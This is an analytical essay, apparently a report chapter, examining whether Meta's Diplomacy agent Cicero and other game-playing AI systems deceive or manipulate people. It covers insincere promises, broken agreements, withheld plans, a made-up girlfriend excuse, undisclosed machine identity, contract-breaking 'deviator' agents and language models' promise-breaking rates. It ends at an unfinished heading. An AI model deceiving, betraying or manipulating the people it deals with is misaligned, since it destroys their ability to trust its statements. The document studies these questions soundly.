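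A simpler explanation is that separate machines handled Cicero's league conversations. Brown and colleagues write that these machines "operated wholly independently." The researchers designed the planner to produce a single action so that Cicero's words and moves would agree, but if each machine ran its own planner, two machines could choose different actions at the same time.

England's machine might then have planned to support England while Germany's machine planned the attack. Each message would have matched the plan behind it, but Cicero would have made two players incompatible promises. Cicero would have had no single plan to be honest about until the machine in charge of orders submitted its choice.

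Delay alone is a weaker explanation, because a message could fail to reflect only what other players wrote in the seconds it took to generate. If Cicero had agreed to the attack several minutes earlier, England's machine would already have had that agreement in its input. The message times would show whether delay could have contributed.

Cicero's promise to defend England if someone invaded was also ambiguous, because it might have referred to that turn or to a later one. If it referred to a later one, Cicero had no real plan for the promise to match.

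The remaining possibility, and the closest to what the critics allege, is that Cicero planned to attack and its language model wrote a reassuring message anyway. This could easily have happened, because the model had few examples of people announcing attacks to their victims and the correspondence filter missed many contradictions. The value-based filter would have favored the reassurance if the message made England less likely to defend itself.

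A missed contradiction and a disagreement between machines both seem more likely than a double reversal, which would require the planner to abandon the attack and then return to it. If the planner had almost always chosen the attack when rerun from that point, a missed contradiction would be the best explanation. An even split between attacking and supporting would suggest an unstable plan or machines that disagreed.

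### Was it premeditated?

Cicero may have planned the attack before it made the promise. If so, the promise was false when Cicero made it, which is one thing that "premeditated" could mean. But Park and colleagues go further, writing that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance so that the other player would leave themselves undefended.

No part of Cicero's published design could have planned a sequence of messages such as first reassuring England and then telling Germany to attack. The planner chose orders, not messages. The value-based filter compared only candidate messages for the same recipient, and only by their effect on the current turn.

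Cicero could still produce a conversation that looked like a scheme. Its language model was trained on thousands of games in which people schemed, and when it wrote to England, its input included Cicero's messages to Germany. It could therefore imitate a human plot one message at a time without planning the whole thing.

Cicero's remark to Germany that England thought Cicero was supporting him is also weaker evidence of premeditation than it appears. The language model had the promise to England in its input when it wrote to Germany, so if Cicero's plan no longer included that support, the model could describe England's mistake correctly whether or not Cicero had meant the promise. The remark does show that Cicero's input text contained enough information to recognize that England was relying on a promise Cicero no longer planned to keep.

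The transcript makes it plausible that Cicero made an insincere promise, but it doesn't show that Cicero planned a fake alliance in advance. Showing that would require evidence that Cicero chose an earlier message for its role in the later attack, and no step in the published design could choose messages on that basis.

### How trust could trigger an attack

The other episode from game 438141 fits the developers' explanation better. Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both players promise to keep empty. According to Park and colleagues, it then quickly proposed that Germany join it in attacking England. They call this betrayal and present it as a failure to uphold a promise, not as proof that the promise was false from the start.

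Frequent replanning could explain this change. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, which is about 18 per movement turn in a game that runs to the end of 1908 and so has 16 such turns. Cicero could recompute its plan at each message.

Brown and colleagues made this process faster for the league. If no new message had arrived, Cicero could reuse its plan for several messages. If it had already written a message that turn, it kept its earlier list of possible actions, added as many as ten new ones for itself and for each player who had written since, and rescored them all. Neither shortcut committed Cicero to its earlier choice.

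The other player's trust could itself cause the plan to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping its promise to England is worth 0.15 to Cicero, and that attacking is worth 0.17 if England leaves its coast unguarded and 0.13 if England guards it.

| | Before England replies | After England accepts the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that England guards its coast | 60% | 20% |
| Expected score from attacking | 0.146 | 0.162 |
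| Expected score from keeping the promise | 0.150 | 0.150 |

At first, keeping the promise is better, so Cicero makes it sincerely. England replies that it will send its fleets north. When the planner runs again, attacking is worth 0.012 more than keeping the promise. If 90% of people would keep their word here, the penalty for breaking it is about 0.0066, which is less than the gain, so Cicero attacks.

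Every message in this example matches Cicero's current plan, as Mike Lewis tweeted it would. England still loses because it believed Cicero. A convincing promise can make the other player more vulnerable, and the planner then treats that vulnerability as an opportunity. Cicero's design allows this without any lie, but whether it happened in game 438141 depends on England's replies and Cicero's forecasts.

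The example also shows a problem with the phrase "changed its mind." A person who can no longer keep a promise may warn the other side. Even when Cicero's promise was sincere, it had no step for correcting the false belief that remained after its plan changed, and the value-based filter could discard a warning because it would help England defend itself.

A demilitarized zone was especially hard for Cicero to honor because people usually expect one to last several turns. Cicero's messages were tied to a list of orders, and any list that kept its units out of the zone for one turn was consistent with the promise. On the next turn, the planner could send a unit in if the gain was large enough.

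Cicero's quick approach to Germany also fits its design, which had a rule for contacting partners in a planned attack but none for telling England that the agreement was over.

### Austria's explanation to Russia

In the Austrian case, Cicero attacked a human player after the two had made a non-aggression agreement. Park and colleagues don't give the season or the exact orders. The exchange probably comes from a video of a person playing against six copies of Cicero, in which Austria made Russia an offer to keep Galicia, the province between them, demilitarized. If so, it took place in a demonstration game, not in one of the 40 league games.

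After the attack, Russia asked, "Can I ask why you stabbed me?" and added that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. Cicero answered, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me." Park and colleagues write that Cicero was explaining its deception. The attack broke the agreement, but a player who strikes first out of fear of being attacked may have meant the original promise.

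The explanation may have been partly true. Cicero's planner discounted a player's promises whenever that player stood to gain by breaking them, so it may have assigned a high probability to a Russian attack. But the language model wrote the explanation without receiving the planner's reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their use of intents limited Cicero's ability to control "explanations for its actions."

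Checking the explanation would require the planner's forecast from before the attack. If the planner predicted that Russia would probably attack Austria, Cicero's answer was accurate, though perhaps only by chance. If it predicted that Russia would keep the peace, the answer gave a false reason for the attack. Neither result would establish whether Cicero had meant the earlier agreement.

Cicero's limited memory could also have contributed. Brown and colleagues capped the input of its text models at 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which also had to cover the board, previous orders and other information. If each message took about 25 tokens, including the names of sender and recipient, the 292 messages in an average game would need about 7,300. Early conversations would therefore have dropped out of the input in most full-length games.

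Once an agreement had dropped out of the imitation model's input, the penalty for breaking it would be even smaller than the small one described earlier, unless later messages or the pattern of moves still suggested peace. This is a possible cause of broken long-term promises in general, but it would explain the attack on Russia only if enough messages had come between the agreement and the attack.

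### The girlfriend on the phone

In the last case, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when it returned, another player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, a falsehood that a change of plans can't explain. Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's lead developers at Meta, had already made the example public, and Park and colleagues took it from her.

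Park and colleagues call the message a "bald-faced lie" and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The message was false and could have had that effect, but Cicero could have written it without calculating that benefit. Its planner did not estimate whether opponents believed they were playing a person.

Imitation is a better explanation, since the language model had learned to chat about personal matters as human players do. It also received the number of seconds since the last message, so it could learn to give excuses after a long silence, as people often do. Nothing in its published list of inputs would have indicated that the servers had failed.

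Cicero's rules for replying also made it unlikely to ignore the question. The list of blocked phrases did not cover the girlfriend excuse, but it included the word "internet." If the list was already in use, it would have blocked "my internet went down," an excuse much closer to the truth.

The experiment made an honest answer difficult, because saying that its servers had crashed could have revealed that Cicero was a machine. Tying Cicero's messages to its planned orders was irrelevant here, because no orders for France or Austria could make a statement about a girlfriend true.

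### What four episodes can show about frequency

Park and colleagues say they found "numerous examples of deception" in the transcripts and that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies." They don't say how many examples they found, how many messages they examined, or how often human players deceived others in the same games. The four episodes they present show that Cicero broke promises and wrote falsehoods, but can't show how often, because Park and colleagues selected them as examples of deception.

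Even if only 1% of the 5,277 messages in the league games were deceptive, there would have been about 53 deceptive messages, or more than one per game. The critics could therefore call the examples numerous while the developers called Cicero largely honest. Wongkamjan and colleagues later flagged fewer than 1% of Cicero's messages as broken commitments, although their detector missed some kinds of false promise.

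Cicero's design supports the word "systematically" better than the examples do. Its planner applied the same rule every turn and broke an agreement whenever another available move scored sufficiently higher, so certain positions regularly led to betrayal. How often those positions arose depended on the games.

For a better estimate, researchers could take a random sample of promises by Cicero and its human opponents and compare each with the orders that followed. They would need to treat promises about the current turn separately from longer agreements, since Cicero's controls covered only the current turn. The released conversations might still be biased, because players who felt cheated may have been more or less willing than others to let Meta publish theirs.

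Park and colleagues also claim that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. If these were supply centers, Cicero's score was more than four times the runner-up's, because the scoring squares each count. But Cicero's planner was strong enough to win many games, and the final score doesn't show how this one would have gone if Cicero had warned England or kept its word.

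### The public exchange

Lewis's tweet and the Reddit answers by MetaAI_Official both date from 2022, before the critique, and both explained broken promises as changes of mind.

Park and colleagues responded with the North Sea case, which they considered proof that changing plans could not explain everything. They were right that one change of plan could not explain the case, but they did not address the independent machines or the possibility of several changes, and they gave no record of Cicero's plan when it wrote to England. The developers' defense, however, does not cover Cicero's false statement about a girlfriend, which did not describe any planned action.

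Park and colleagues also objected that the *Science* paper had not reported their examples. That is fair for individual broken promises, but Bakhtin and colleagues had acknowledged in general terms that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans.

Before the critique appeared, the developers had also warned in their supplementary materials that a conversational agent might learn to nudge people toward its objective, and had mentioned fraud as a possible misuse. Brown and colleagues wrote that any manipulation through Cicero's intents was "limited to plans in a board game" and called for more research before anyone used the technology in the real world.

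When *Patterns* published the critique in May 2024, Meta told the press that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. The statement addressed the risk from Cicero but not whether it had lied to England. It also didn't answer the critics' broader argument that AI systems can "unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when their developers try to make them honest.

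The recorded cases support that argument only in part. Cicero's language model did learn from people who lied and made up excuses. But its developers chose to let it break promises with little penalty, replan often and run on separate machines. If Meta kept the plans that each machine held when Cicero wrote to England, publishing them could help settle the dispute over the North Sea.

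## Whether Cicero's conduct counts as deception or manipulation

Even a complete record of Cicero's plans might not settle whether it deceived people, because researchers disagree about what deception is. The dispute also covers five different kinds of conduct:

- Cicero stated a falsehood when it blamed its absence on a phone call with a girlfriend.
- It may have promised insincerely when it offered to defend England in the North Sea.
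- It broke promises that it may have meant at the time, such as its non-aggression agreement with Russia.
- It withheld plans, as when it asked Russia about Norway but did not mention the fleet it planned to send against Russia.
- It played 40 league games without disclosing that it was a machine.

Philosophers commonly define deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). An athlete can deceive with a feint, and a speaker can deceive by leaving something out, without saying anything false. Lying is narrower because, on the traditional definition, which Park and colleagues cite, a liar must say something they believe to be false and intend the listener to believe it.

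Both definitions assume a speaker with beliefs and intentions. Cicero had a planner that scored moves and a language model that wrote text, and it isn't obvious that either believed or intended anything. Some researchers have therefore dropped intention from the definition, while others have tried to define intention through behavior that they could test in experiments.

### Definitions without intention

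Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes accidents. The other outcome can be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text, so a system can deceive without aiming to mislead people. The girlfriend excuse would count as deception if Cicero regularly made up such excuses, even if it was only copying what people write.

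They add that, for reducing risk, the relevant question is whether the behavior would count as deceptive in a human. This standard can conflict with their definition. If a person sincerely promises to stay out of Burgundy and later changes their mind, most people would call them unreliable rather than deceptive. But a planner that regularly breaks such promises to win also regularly leaves its allies with false beliefs.

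Wongkamjan and colleagues count these cases as deception. In their example, Germany agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark to defend against France, and doesn't tell England. They accept that Germany may not have intended to deceive, but still call this deception because the agreement changed England's beliefs and could affect its decisions. By this standard, what Andrew Goff called Cicero's accidental "lies" were deception too. This stretches the usual meaning of the word, since England's belief was accurate when Germany agreed, and Germany only failed to correct it after it became false.

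Two more recent definitions also leave out intention but give more weight to the deceiver's benefit. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception as a misrepresentation that can cause some behavior in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey, focuses on whether the recipient forms a false belief and then acts in a way that benefits the system. Under the survey's definition, the girlfriend excuse would count as deception only if the other player then did something that benefited Cicero, and Park and colleagues give no evidence of that.

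In an appendix, Park and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems may really have beliefs and goals. They draw on functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a goal because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. On one version of this view, a system has a goal if its behavior can't be explained without attributing that goal to it. One of their examples is the girlfriend excuse, which they explain by Cicero's goal of winning through trust.

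This is a poor example, because imitation explains the excuse at least as well. The argument works better for Cicero's moves, which would be hard to explain without assuming it was trying to win. Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't depend on the argument, because it doesn't require a system to have goals.

### An intention-based test

Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli kept intention in their definition but expressed it in terms of behavior, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the conditions. An agent S deceives a target T about a statement φ if:

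1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. It intended the outcome if it would be willing to switch policies were the outcome certain to happen anyway.

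Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender is strong with 90% probability and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. The attacker sees whether the defender stands firm or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak one. A weak defender gets one point for retreating and two points for avoiding an attack:

| Weak defender's choice | If the attacker attacks anyone who retreats | If the attacker never attacks |
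|---|---|---|
| Stand firm | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

The weak defender stands firm, and the attacker stays away. The attacker has a false belief, because it acts as though the defender were strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen the weakness. If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would retreat and get three points, so it stands firm to prevent the attack. The defender has therefore deceived the attacker without making any statement.

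The same reasoning applies to Cicero's value-based filter. In the earlier invented example, Cicero planned to enter Munich, and the filter dropped the message that announced the attack. Suppose instead that Germany had a 30% chance of blocking the attack whatever Cicero wrote. All three messages would score 0.185, so the filter would not drop any of them, and Cicero would be as likely to send the warning as either of the others. The filter therefore dropped the warning because of its effect on Germany's orders, which satisfies the intention condition. If Germany left Munich open but would have blocked an attack it knew about, it had a false belief that Cicero did not share.

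Withholding a plan can therefore meet all three conditions, at least when the filter acted. But the conditions, as Sahbane and colleagues restate them, require S to cause T's decision, not T's false belief. A human player who keeps quiet about an attack so that the victim won't defend would also meet them, so most good Diplomacy players would count as deceivers. The same paper's informal definition is stricter because it requires causing the false belief. Under that definition, dropping a warning would count as deception only if what Cicero wrote instead caused Germany's false belief.

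Showing that an insincere promise was deceptive would take more evidence. If Cicero planned to attack England when it promised support, England probably had a false belief that Cicero didn't share. But the language model may have written the promise only because people write such things, without the filter scoring it higher than the alternatives. The promise would then be false and useful to Cicero, but Cicero would not have intended its effect. To tell whether it did, researchers would need the other candidate messages and their scores as well as Cicero's plan.

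A sincere promise doesn't meet the conditions, because Cicero acts as though the promised move will happen when it writes the message. If Cicero later changes its plan and the filter blocks a message warning the other player, that counts as withholding information. The girlfriend excuse probably doesn't meet the conditions either, because no known step in Cicero's process selected it for its effect on the other player's orders.

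On this account, intending to influence someone isn't enough for deception. When Cicero persuaded an ally to support an attack and then carried it out, it influenced the ally without giving them a false belief about the attack. In one of Sahbane and colleagues' experiments, a training method that removed an agent's influence over its partner prevented deception but also kept the agent from telling its partner anything useful.

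### How much a single false message shows

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that a deceptive-looking message is weak evidence of what produced it. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, but the denial has nothing to do with the trade or with misleading anyone. He considers Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining why a system produced a falsehood.

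Cicero also chose its words partly by chance. It used nucleus sampling, which picks each next word at random from the most likely options, in this case those that together made up 90% of the probability. One false message therefore doesn't show that the language model gave the falsehood a higher probability than a truthful alternative.

Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that benefit a system with falsehoods that don't. For Cicero, researchers could compare how often it promised peace when it planned to attack with how often it announced an attack when it planned peace. If the false promises were much more common, chance would be a poor explanation. But the language model could have learned that pattern from people, so the result wouldn't show that Cicero had invented the strategy. Shkolnikov treats the origin of a strategy as a separate question.

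He also warns against treating a model's after-the-fact explanation as evidence of its earlier reasons. The warning applies to the message in which Cicero told Russia it had attacked because it expected Russia to attack first.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also requires a deceiver to privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone. This is often hard to establish for a language model, but Cicero's planner stored its intended moves as explicit orders, so a record of them could show whether its promises met the requirement. The girlfriend excuse would not meet it, because the language model apparently had no information about the server failure. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces incorrect information, and the excuse fits hallucination better.

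### Manipulation

A person can be manipulated without forming a false belief. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat deception as a special case of manipulation. In their example of manipulation with the truth, someone tells a person about recent plane crashes to stop them from boarding a plane. They do not settle on one definition of manipulation but describe four features that definitions draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

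In an informal sense, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Cicero's language model had no such incentive, because training never rewarded its messages for their effect. In a more formal sense, an incentive exists if the system's actions can affect its payoff through a person's behavior. Cicero's value-based filter relied on this connection.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect some objective. Cicero's message filter did this one turn at a time. Carroll and colleagues also summarize a stricter test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which requires the chosen action to be at least as good as any alternative. Cicero would often fail this test because it picked at random among the messages that passed the filter. It is easier to argue that Cicero intended to avoid harmful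 messages than that it intended to send the particular message it chose.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. Cicero's opponents knew that every player was trying to influence them, but not that one player was a machine that scored its messages by their likely effect. Carroll and colleagues leave open which of these facts a person must know to count as aware.

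*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely. For example, a player might recognize Cicero's flattery and still be swayed by it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on concealment, defining manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them. Cicero's overall objective was not hidden, since all players want to win, but its immediate objective, such as taking Munich, often was. Whether Cicero's conduct fits this definition therefore depends on which objective the definition refers to.

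Harm does little to distinguish manipulation from good play. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. In Diplomacy, any message that improves Cicero's score harms someone by this definition.

### Applying the tests

The table shows how Park and colleagues' functional definition, Ward and colleagues' formal conditions and Carroll and colleagues' four features apply to the five kinds of conduct.

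| Conduct | Deception: functional definition | Deception: intention-based conditions | Manipulation | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a falsehood | Yes, if such excuses were a regular pattern | Probably not | Probably not, if intent is necessary | Mostly the definition |
| Promising insincerely | Yes, if it happened regularly | Yes, if Cicero selected the promise for its effect | Yes, on the same condition | Missing facts about Cicero's plans and candidate messages |
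| Breaking a sincere promise | Disputed | No | Not through the promise itself | The definition |
| Withholding a plan | Yes, if Cicero's messages regularly caused false beliefs | Yes, when the filter acted and the victim would otherwise have defended | Strongest case, unless players' general awareness counts as assent | Both |
| Hiding that it was a machine | Yes | Not by Cicero, but arguably by Meta | Covert, but Cicero did not plan it | The definition, and who counts as the deceiver |

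More data would help most in judging the insincere promises. Even with perfect records of the broken promises, people would disagree about whether a sincere promise can become deceptive after the speaker changes their mind. The case for intentional influence is strongest for withholding information, which the developers openly designed Cicero to do, rather than for the false statements that attracted most attention.

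### Does agreeing to play mean agreeing to be deceived?

Diplomacy players accept that their opponents may lie, which is a good reason to blame Cicero no more than a human player for a broken promise. But their acceptance doesn't rule out deception. Poker players accept bluffing, and a successful bluff still creates a false belief. Park and colleagues accordingly count bluffs by Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, as deception.

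Diplomacy players clearly give weight to what others tell them, so the game's norms don't stop Cicero's conduct from counting as deception. Even in the 2024 games, where people knew a machine was playing, they marked only about one in seven of Cicero's messages as lies.

The norms matter more for manipulation, because Carroll and colleagues distinguish it from persuasion partly by whether people are aware of the influence and assent to it. A player who joins a game of Diplomacy knows that others will try to influence them and agrees to it. But this awareness is general, so Germany may know that Cicero could be hiding something without knowing that its suggestion to move to Holland serves an attack on Munich. Most of Cicero's messages about moves were persuasion if general awareness is enough, but many could be manipulation if people must recognize the particular attempt.

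### The undisclosed machine

Players who accept lies about moves haven't necessarily agreed to play against a machine without knowing it. According to Brown and colleagues, webDiplomacy's general notice about AI research also said that certain game modes let users play against AI agents, which could lead players to expect only people in the other modes. The league hid usernames, so players accepted not knowing who they were playing, but they could still assume their opponents were people.

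Meta's team wanted to test whether Cicero could pass as human. They also wanted to compare it fairly with human players, which would have been harder if people had been biased for or against cooperating with a player they knew was a machine.

This is a reasonable argument about experimental design, but it weakens the argument from consent. If the information mattered that much to players, it is hard to claim that they had implicitly agreed to do without it.

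Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that the team knew Cicero wasn't ready to pass as human if players questioned it in conversation. Not telling players that Cicero was an AI therefore made its test easier, because they had little reason to ask.

If letting players assume Cicero was human was deception, Meta's team was more responsible for it than Cicero was. The team knew players were likely to assume this and relied on it for the experiment, whereas no published step in Cicero chose messages to make it seem human. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* instead argues that Cicero met Ward and colleagues' definition of deception about both its intentions and its identity, because it caused players to accept things as true that it did not itself treat as true when acting. The value-based filter supports this for Cicero's intentions,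 but the case study describes no similar mechanism for its identity.

Meta's team told participants about Cicero, asked for consent to publish the conversations, and offered ways to contact the authors directly. Popular Science reports that players learned about Cicero after the game ended, but Brown and colleagues write that the team told them after the experiments ended. If Brown and colleagues are right, someone who played on the first day, 19 August, would have waited until at least 13 October to find out, and could have met Cicero again in the meantime.

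A player who agreed afterward to have a conversation published also hadn't necessarily agreed beforehand to take part in an experiment. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* calls the participants "consenting players in a recreational online league." They had consented to play Diplomacy, but Meta's account doesn't show that they had consented to this study.

In their 2024 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues showed that researchers could study Cicero with informed players, who all consented and could withdraw at any time. Their results also support Meta's concern, since people lied to Cicero more often than to each other. As a compromise, Meta could have told everyone in the league that some games might include a machine, without saying which. Some players would still have tried to identify it, but they would have known what they were agreeing to.

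## Deception by other Diplomacy agents, with and without language

Cicero combined a language model, a planner trained for Diplomacy and controls meant to keep its messages honest. Its record alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed to its broken promises, but researchers have built other Diplomacy agents that lack one or more of them. Two weeks after Meta announced Cicero, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published agents that could break an agreement without using language. By 2025, general-purpose chatbots with no Diplomacy training were making promises in English and failing to keep many of them.

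Agents that cannot communicate make no promises, but they can still surprise their neighbors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a no-press game between Diplodocus, Meta's earlier agent, and Markus Zijlstra, who co-wrote the Cicero paper. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved early into one of Zijlstra's Austrian home centers, which players often treat as an act of war. Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position.

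### Agreements without language

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied when artificial agents keep their agreements in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. They took no-press agents that had learned from human games and then from reinforcement learning, and gave them a way to make formal contracts about the next turn:

D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

Rᵢ is the set of actions that player *i* may still choose under the contract, and Rⱼ is the same for player *j*. To keep the contract, an agent sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose Austria's policy gives 50% to attacking Italy, 30% to attacking Russia and 20% to holding. Once Austria agrees to peace with Italy, the probability of attacking Russia rises to 60% and that of holding to 40%.

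The team tested two kinds of contract. A peace contract forbids each player to move into a province the other occupies, to enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or to help anyone else do so. An exact contract fixes every order that both players will give next turn. To find a good exact contract, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it and looks for a high Nash product, a standard formula from bargaining theory:

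(uᵢ − dᵢ) · (uⱼ − dⱼ)

Here u is a player's estimated chance of winning with the deal, and d is the chance without a deal. A deal that adds four percentage points for each player has a product of 0.0016. One that adds seven points for one player and one point for the other has a product of 0.0007, so the formula favors even deals. Each agent could choose only one exact contract per turn, so it would usually choose a better offer over a lopsided one.

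When no agent could break a contract, negotiating helped agents win. Agents that made exact contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with the same underlying policy. Peace contracts gave an advantage of up to 56%.

### Agents that break contracts and agents that punish them

Kramár and colleagues next let some agents break their contracts, as the rules of Diplomacy allow. Their Simple Deviator accepts contracts and then ignores them. Their Conditional Deviator accepts a contract and then picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming that its partner will comply. If Italy has agreed to send its army elsewhere, a Conditional Deviator playing Austria assumes that the border will be open when it evaluates an attack.

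Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. A player who won three times as often as each of six opponents would win a third of all games, compared with a seventh if all seven were equally strong.

This agent gains from breaking agreements because its partners act on them and it compares moves by their expected value. It does not imitate human liars, and it cannot use language to mislead anyone. Cicero's planner compared moves in a similar way but relied less on other players' promises.

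The team then tested two defenses. A Binary Negotiator refuses all further deals with an agent that has broken one. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some mixes of players reversed it. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to hurt the offender, by ranking its own actions for the rest of the game according to:

Vᵢ − α · Vⱼ

Vᵢ is the Sanctioning Agent's own chance of winning and Vⱼ is the offender's. The team set α to 1, which gives both equal importance. Suppose France has broken a contract with Germany, and Germany can attack either Russia or France. With invented numbers:

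| Germany's action | Germany's chance of winning | France's chance of winning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Russia | 20% | 25% | −5 |
| Attack France | 17% | 15% | +2 |

Germany attacks France, although this lowers Germany's chance of winning by three percentage points. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than Sanctioning Agents did.

A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for even a slight gain, so it provokes punishment early. To see what a more patient agent could achieve, the researchers built a Learned Deviator. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one rises above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The team tried many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair.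 The best settings gave these results:

| | Peace contracts | Exact contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Deviator's wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent's | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

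Against partners that never retaliated, breaking contracts at least doubled a deviator's wins. Against six partners that did retaliate, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%, if every game has one winner. The Learned Deviator waits to break a contract until its opponents are already weak, so its high share of wins after a break doesn't mean that breaking a contract wins half of all games. Kramár and colleagues point out that people sometimes play the same way, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

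The Learned Deviator had no rule favoring honesty, so its near-perfect record of honesty came entirely from how the other players responded. Cicero's planner, by contrast, did not account for lost trust.

Punishment is also a fragile way to keep agents honest. The punisher gives something up, and gives up more when many agents break their contracts. The researchers found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only nearly stable, since an agent that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts. All of the players were programs, and people may punish less reliably.

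### Language models with no Diplomacy training

*Democratizing Diplomacy*, an August 2025 preprint by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, describes software that lets ordinary language models play full-press Diplomacy in natural language, without specialized training. A peer-reviewed version followed in March 2026 with the same figures for broken promises.

The software describes the board in text and gives each model a private diary and a rating of every other player, from enemy to ally. The models exchange messages and then write their orders. The basic prompt gives them a goal of 18 supply centers and includes the advice to "expand aggressively," but it has no instruction to be honest. Unlike Cicero's filters, the software doesn't check messages against orders during play.

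In the main tests, the model under study played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games could last until 1925. To measure how well models kept their promises, the researchers analyzed eight games for each of four models. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified France's promises and sorted them by type. Another compared them with the orders France gave that turn. It counted a promise as broken if France attacked after promising not to, helped someone else attack, or failed to do what it had promised.

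| Model playing France | Defense promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Promises of a joint attack broken | Support promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises, the lowest rate of the four models, and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, the highest. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, which all four models often broke, but differences in what the two models promised explain little of the gap. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48%.

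Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, because they kept promises that were easy to keep and broke those that limited their freedom, but poor play could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and with the basic prompts Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. To keep a promise of support, a model must write a correct support order. The order prompt did not list possible supports for other players' units, so models had to work these out themselves. Depending on the model, the game rejected 6% to 14% of all orders as invalid.

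The neutrality column is therefore better evidence of betrayal than the much higher figures to its right, since a model seldom breaks a promise of neutrality merely by failing to act. Kimi-K2 broke these promises about three times as often as Gemini, but eight games per model is a small sample.

The researchers tested the reliability of the judging on 50 messages by comparing GPT-4o with itself at three settings for randomness. The judgments agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

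κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 84% observed agreement, a kappa of 0.5 implies that chance would have produced about 68% agreement, since (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. GPT-4o was moderately consistent, but this doesn't show that a human expert would have agreed with it.

The counts also mix insincere promises with changes of mind and botched orders, because the judge was prompted to compare only promises and orders. The software does collect evidence that could separate them, since each model must summarize, after negotiating, the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them." A broken promise would be much stronger evidence of a lie if the model had already said it didn't intend to keep it, although a model's statement of its own intentions may be unreliable.

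One comparison suggests that talking can restrain a strong player. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points. With messages, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the two leads was significant, but they suspect that friendly relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies.

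### The stories about o3 and Claude

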